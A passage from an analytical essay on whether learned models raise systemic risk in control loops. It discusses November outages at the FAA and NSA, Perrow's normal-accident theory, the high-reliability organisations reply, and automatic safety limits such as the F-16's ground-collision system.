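| 11 November | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, due to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, apparently including urgent security patches |

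The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage. A cluster like this can easily be a coincidence. Judging whether it was would require knowing how many such outages happen in an ordinary week, including those that would attract little attention on their own.

The FAA's outage looks most like a cascade. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the agency's network contractor, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router. Moving one circuit from copper wire to fibre had worsened the problem. About 1,000 connection attempts arrived every four to five seconds and overwhelmed ageing equipment. The instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, and the FAA halted departures nationwide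 for more than four hours.

The network recovered once L3Harris blocked two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the halt. The maker of the router where the flood began says the device worked as its installer had configured it. The blame therefore remains in dispute, but none of the competing explanations involves a learned model.

Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to AI, and the link is indirect. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and an alert in October prompted organisations to patch them quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not "come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

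If Clayton is right, the trouble came from how people responded to a correct result. The flaws the AI found were real, so it made no model error, and it was not part of a control loop at the NSA. A more accurate AI would not have helped, because it would have found more flaws and so created more urgent patches. Releasing the patches in stages would reduce the danger but give attackers more time to use the flaws.

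The episode supports a different argument, that AI can raise systemic risk by making many organisations change their systems at once. An urgent patch prompts these simultaneous changes, and the hurry leaves little room to absorb errors. The net effect could still be good, because attackers might have found the same flaws. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. If so, the pressure to patch quickly will probably continue.

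### The errors grow or spread instead of dying out

Whether an error dies out depends on gain, delay and coupling, and a learned model can make each of these better or worse. Some conventional cruise controls amplify disturbances, while some learned controllers damp them. This premise therefore has to be tested separately for each system.

If engineers add safety devices to a system that fails the test, Perrow argues, each device becomes another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The health checks at AWS, the trading pauses in the Flash Crash and Waymo's requests for confirmation at dark signals support his argument, since each was a precaution that made an incident worse.

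To see how far this reply goes, suppose a plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. Each safety device stops 80% of the accidents that get past the others, but also has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that no other device can stop.

| Safety devices | Original accidents that still happen | Accidents the devices cause | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
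| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.31% |
| 4 | Almost none | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The third device makes the plant less safe, as Perrow would expect, but the plant is still far safer with four devices than with none. The added complexity is therefore a reason to choose devices carefully rather than avoid them.

Safety devices can also change how people behave. Staff may take less care because they expect a device to catch their mistakes, as some officers reportedly did with Maven. Managers may run the system faster or closer to its limits, which uses up the safety margin the device provided.

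A learned monitor has these drawbacks too, but it may detect trouble that people and fixed thresholds miss, and earlier detection gives an error less time to grow. The PHP flaws are one example. Another is a bug in Java that the security company Calif found with AI's help in November 2026. Oracle, which owns Java, then released a fix. Waymo's low rate of rear-ending other vehicles also suggests that its cars react sooner to slowing traffic or leave more room.

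### Operators cannot catch the errors in time

This premise is often true of fast loops but often false of slower ones. A driver needs several seconds to take over, while a trading program can act in a fraction of a second. But California's regulators acted on the robotaxis' freeway errors after a handful of incidents, apparently before anyone was hurt. FAA officials could halt departures before engineers had found the cause, because aircraft still on the ground do not need guidance in the air.

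Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, offered a broader reply to Perrow. They studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety ahead of output, train constantly, have people check one another's work and treat small errors as warnings. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank. Such organisations can follow strict procedures in normal times and improvise when they have to, a combination Perrow thought unworkable.

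Dulac, Marais and Leveson criticise both schools. They argue that the high-reliability researchers oversimplify the problem. Air traffic control has a good record partly because its designers kept it loosely coupled, so that record does not show that skilled staff can manage tight coupling. Reliable parts and people also do not guarantee safety, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander showed. A sensible improvised fix for a local problem can cause an accident elsewhere, because nobody there can see the whole system.

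They consider Perrow too pessimistic, however, because engineers can remove dangerous interactions from the design and set limits that the whole system must respect, as well as add devices. For a control loop with a learned model, this means identifying which states the system must never enter and what will keep it out of them even if the model is wrong and the operator is slow.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which saved an unconscious student pilot in 2016, enforces a limit of this kind. At that dive rate, the aircraft would have covered the last 3,000 feet in about three seconds, too little time for anyone on the ground to help.

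The system predicted the aircraft's path, compared it with a terrain map and carried out a fixed manoeuvre, all without a learned model. The rescue is therefore evidence that automation can catch errors when people cannot, but not that machine learning can. It is also a single case. To measure the system's full benefit, researchers would have to compare crashes per flight hour with and without it, including any crashes it caused.

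A similar device could protect a system from a learned controller's errors if engineers can define the danger as clearly as a collision with the ground. A harmful trade or a misleading recommendation in a control room is much harder to define. In the control room, a person may still be the last check, even if that person has little time to act.
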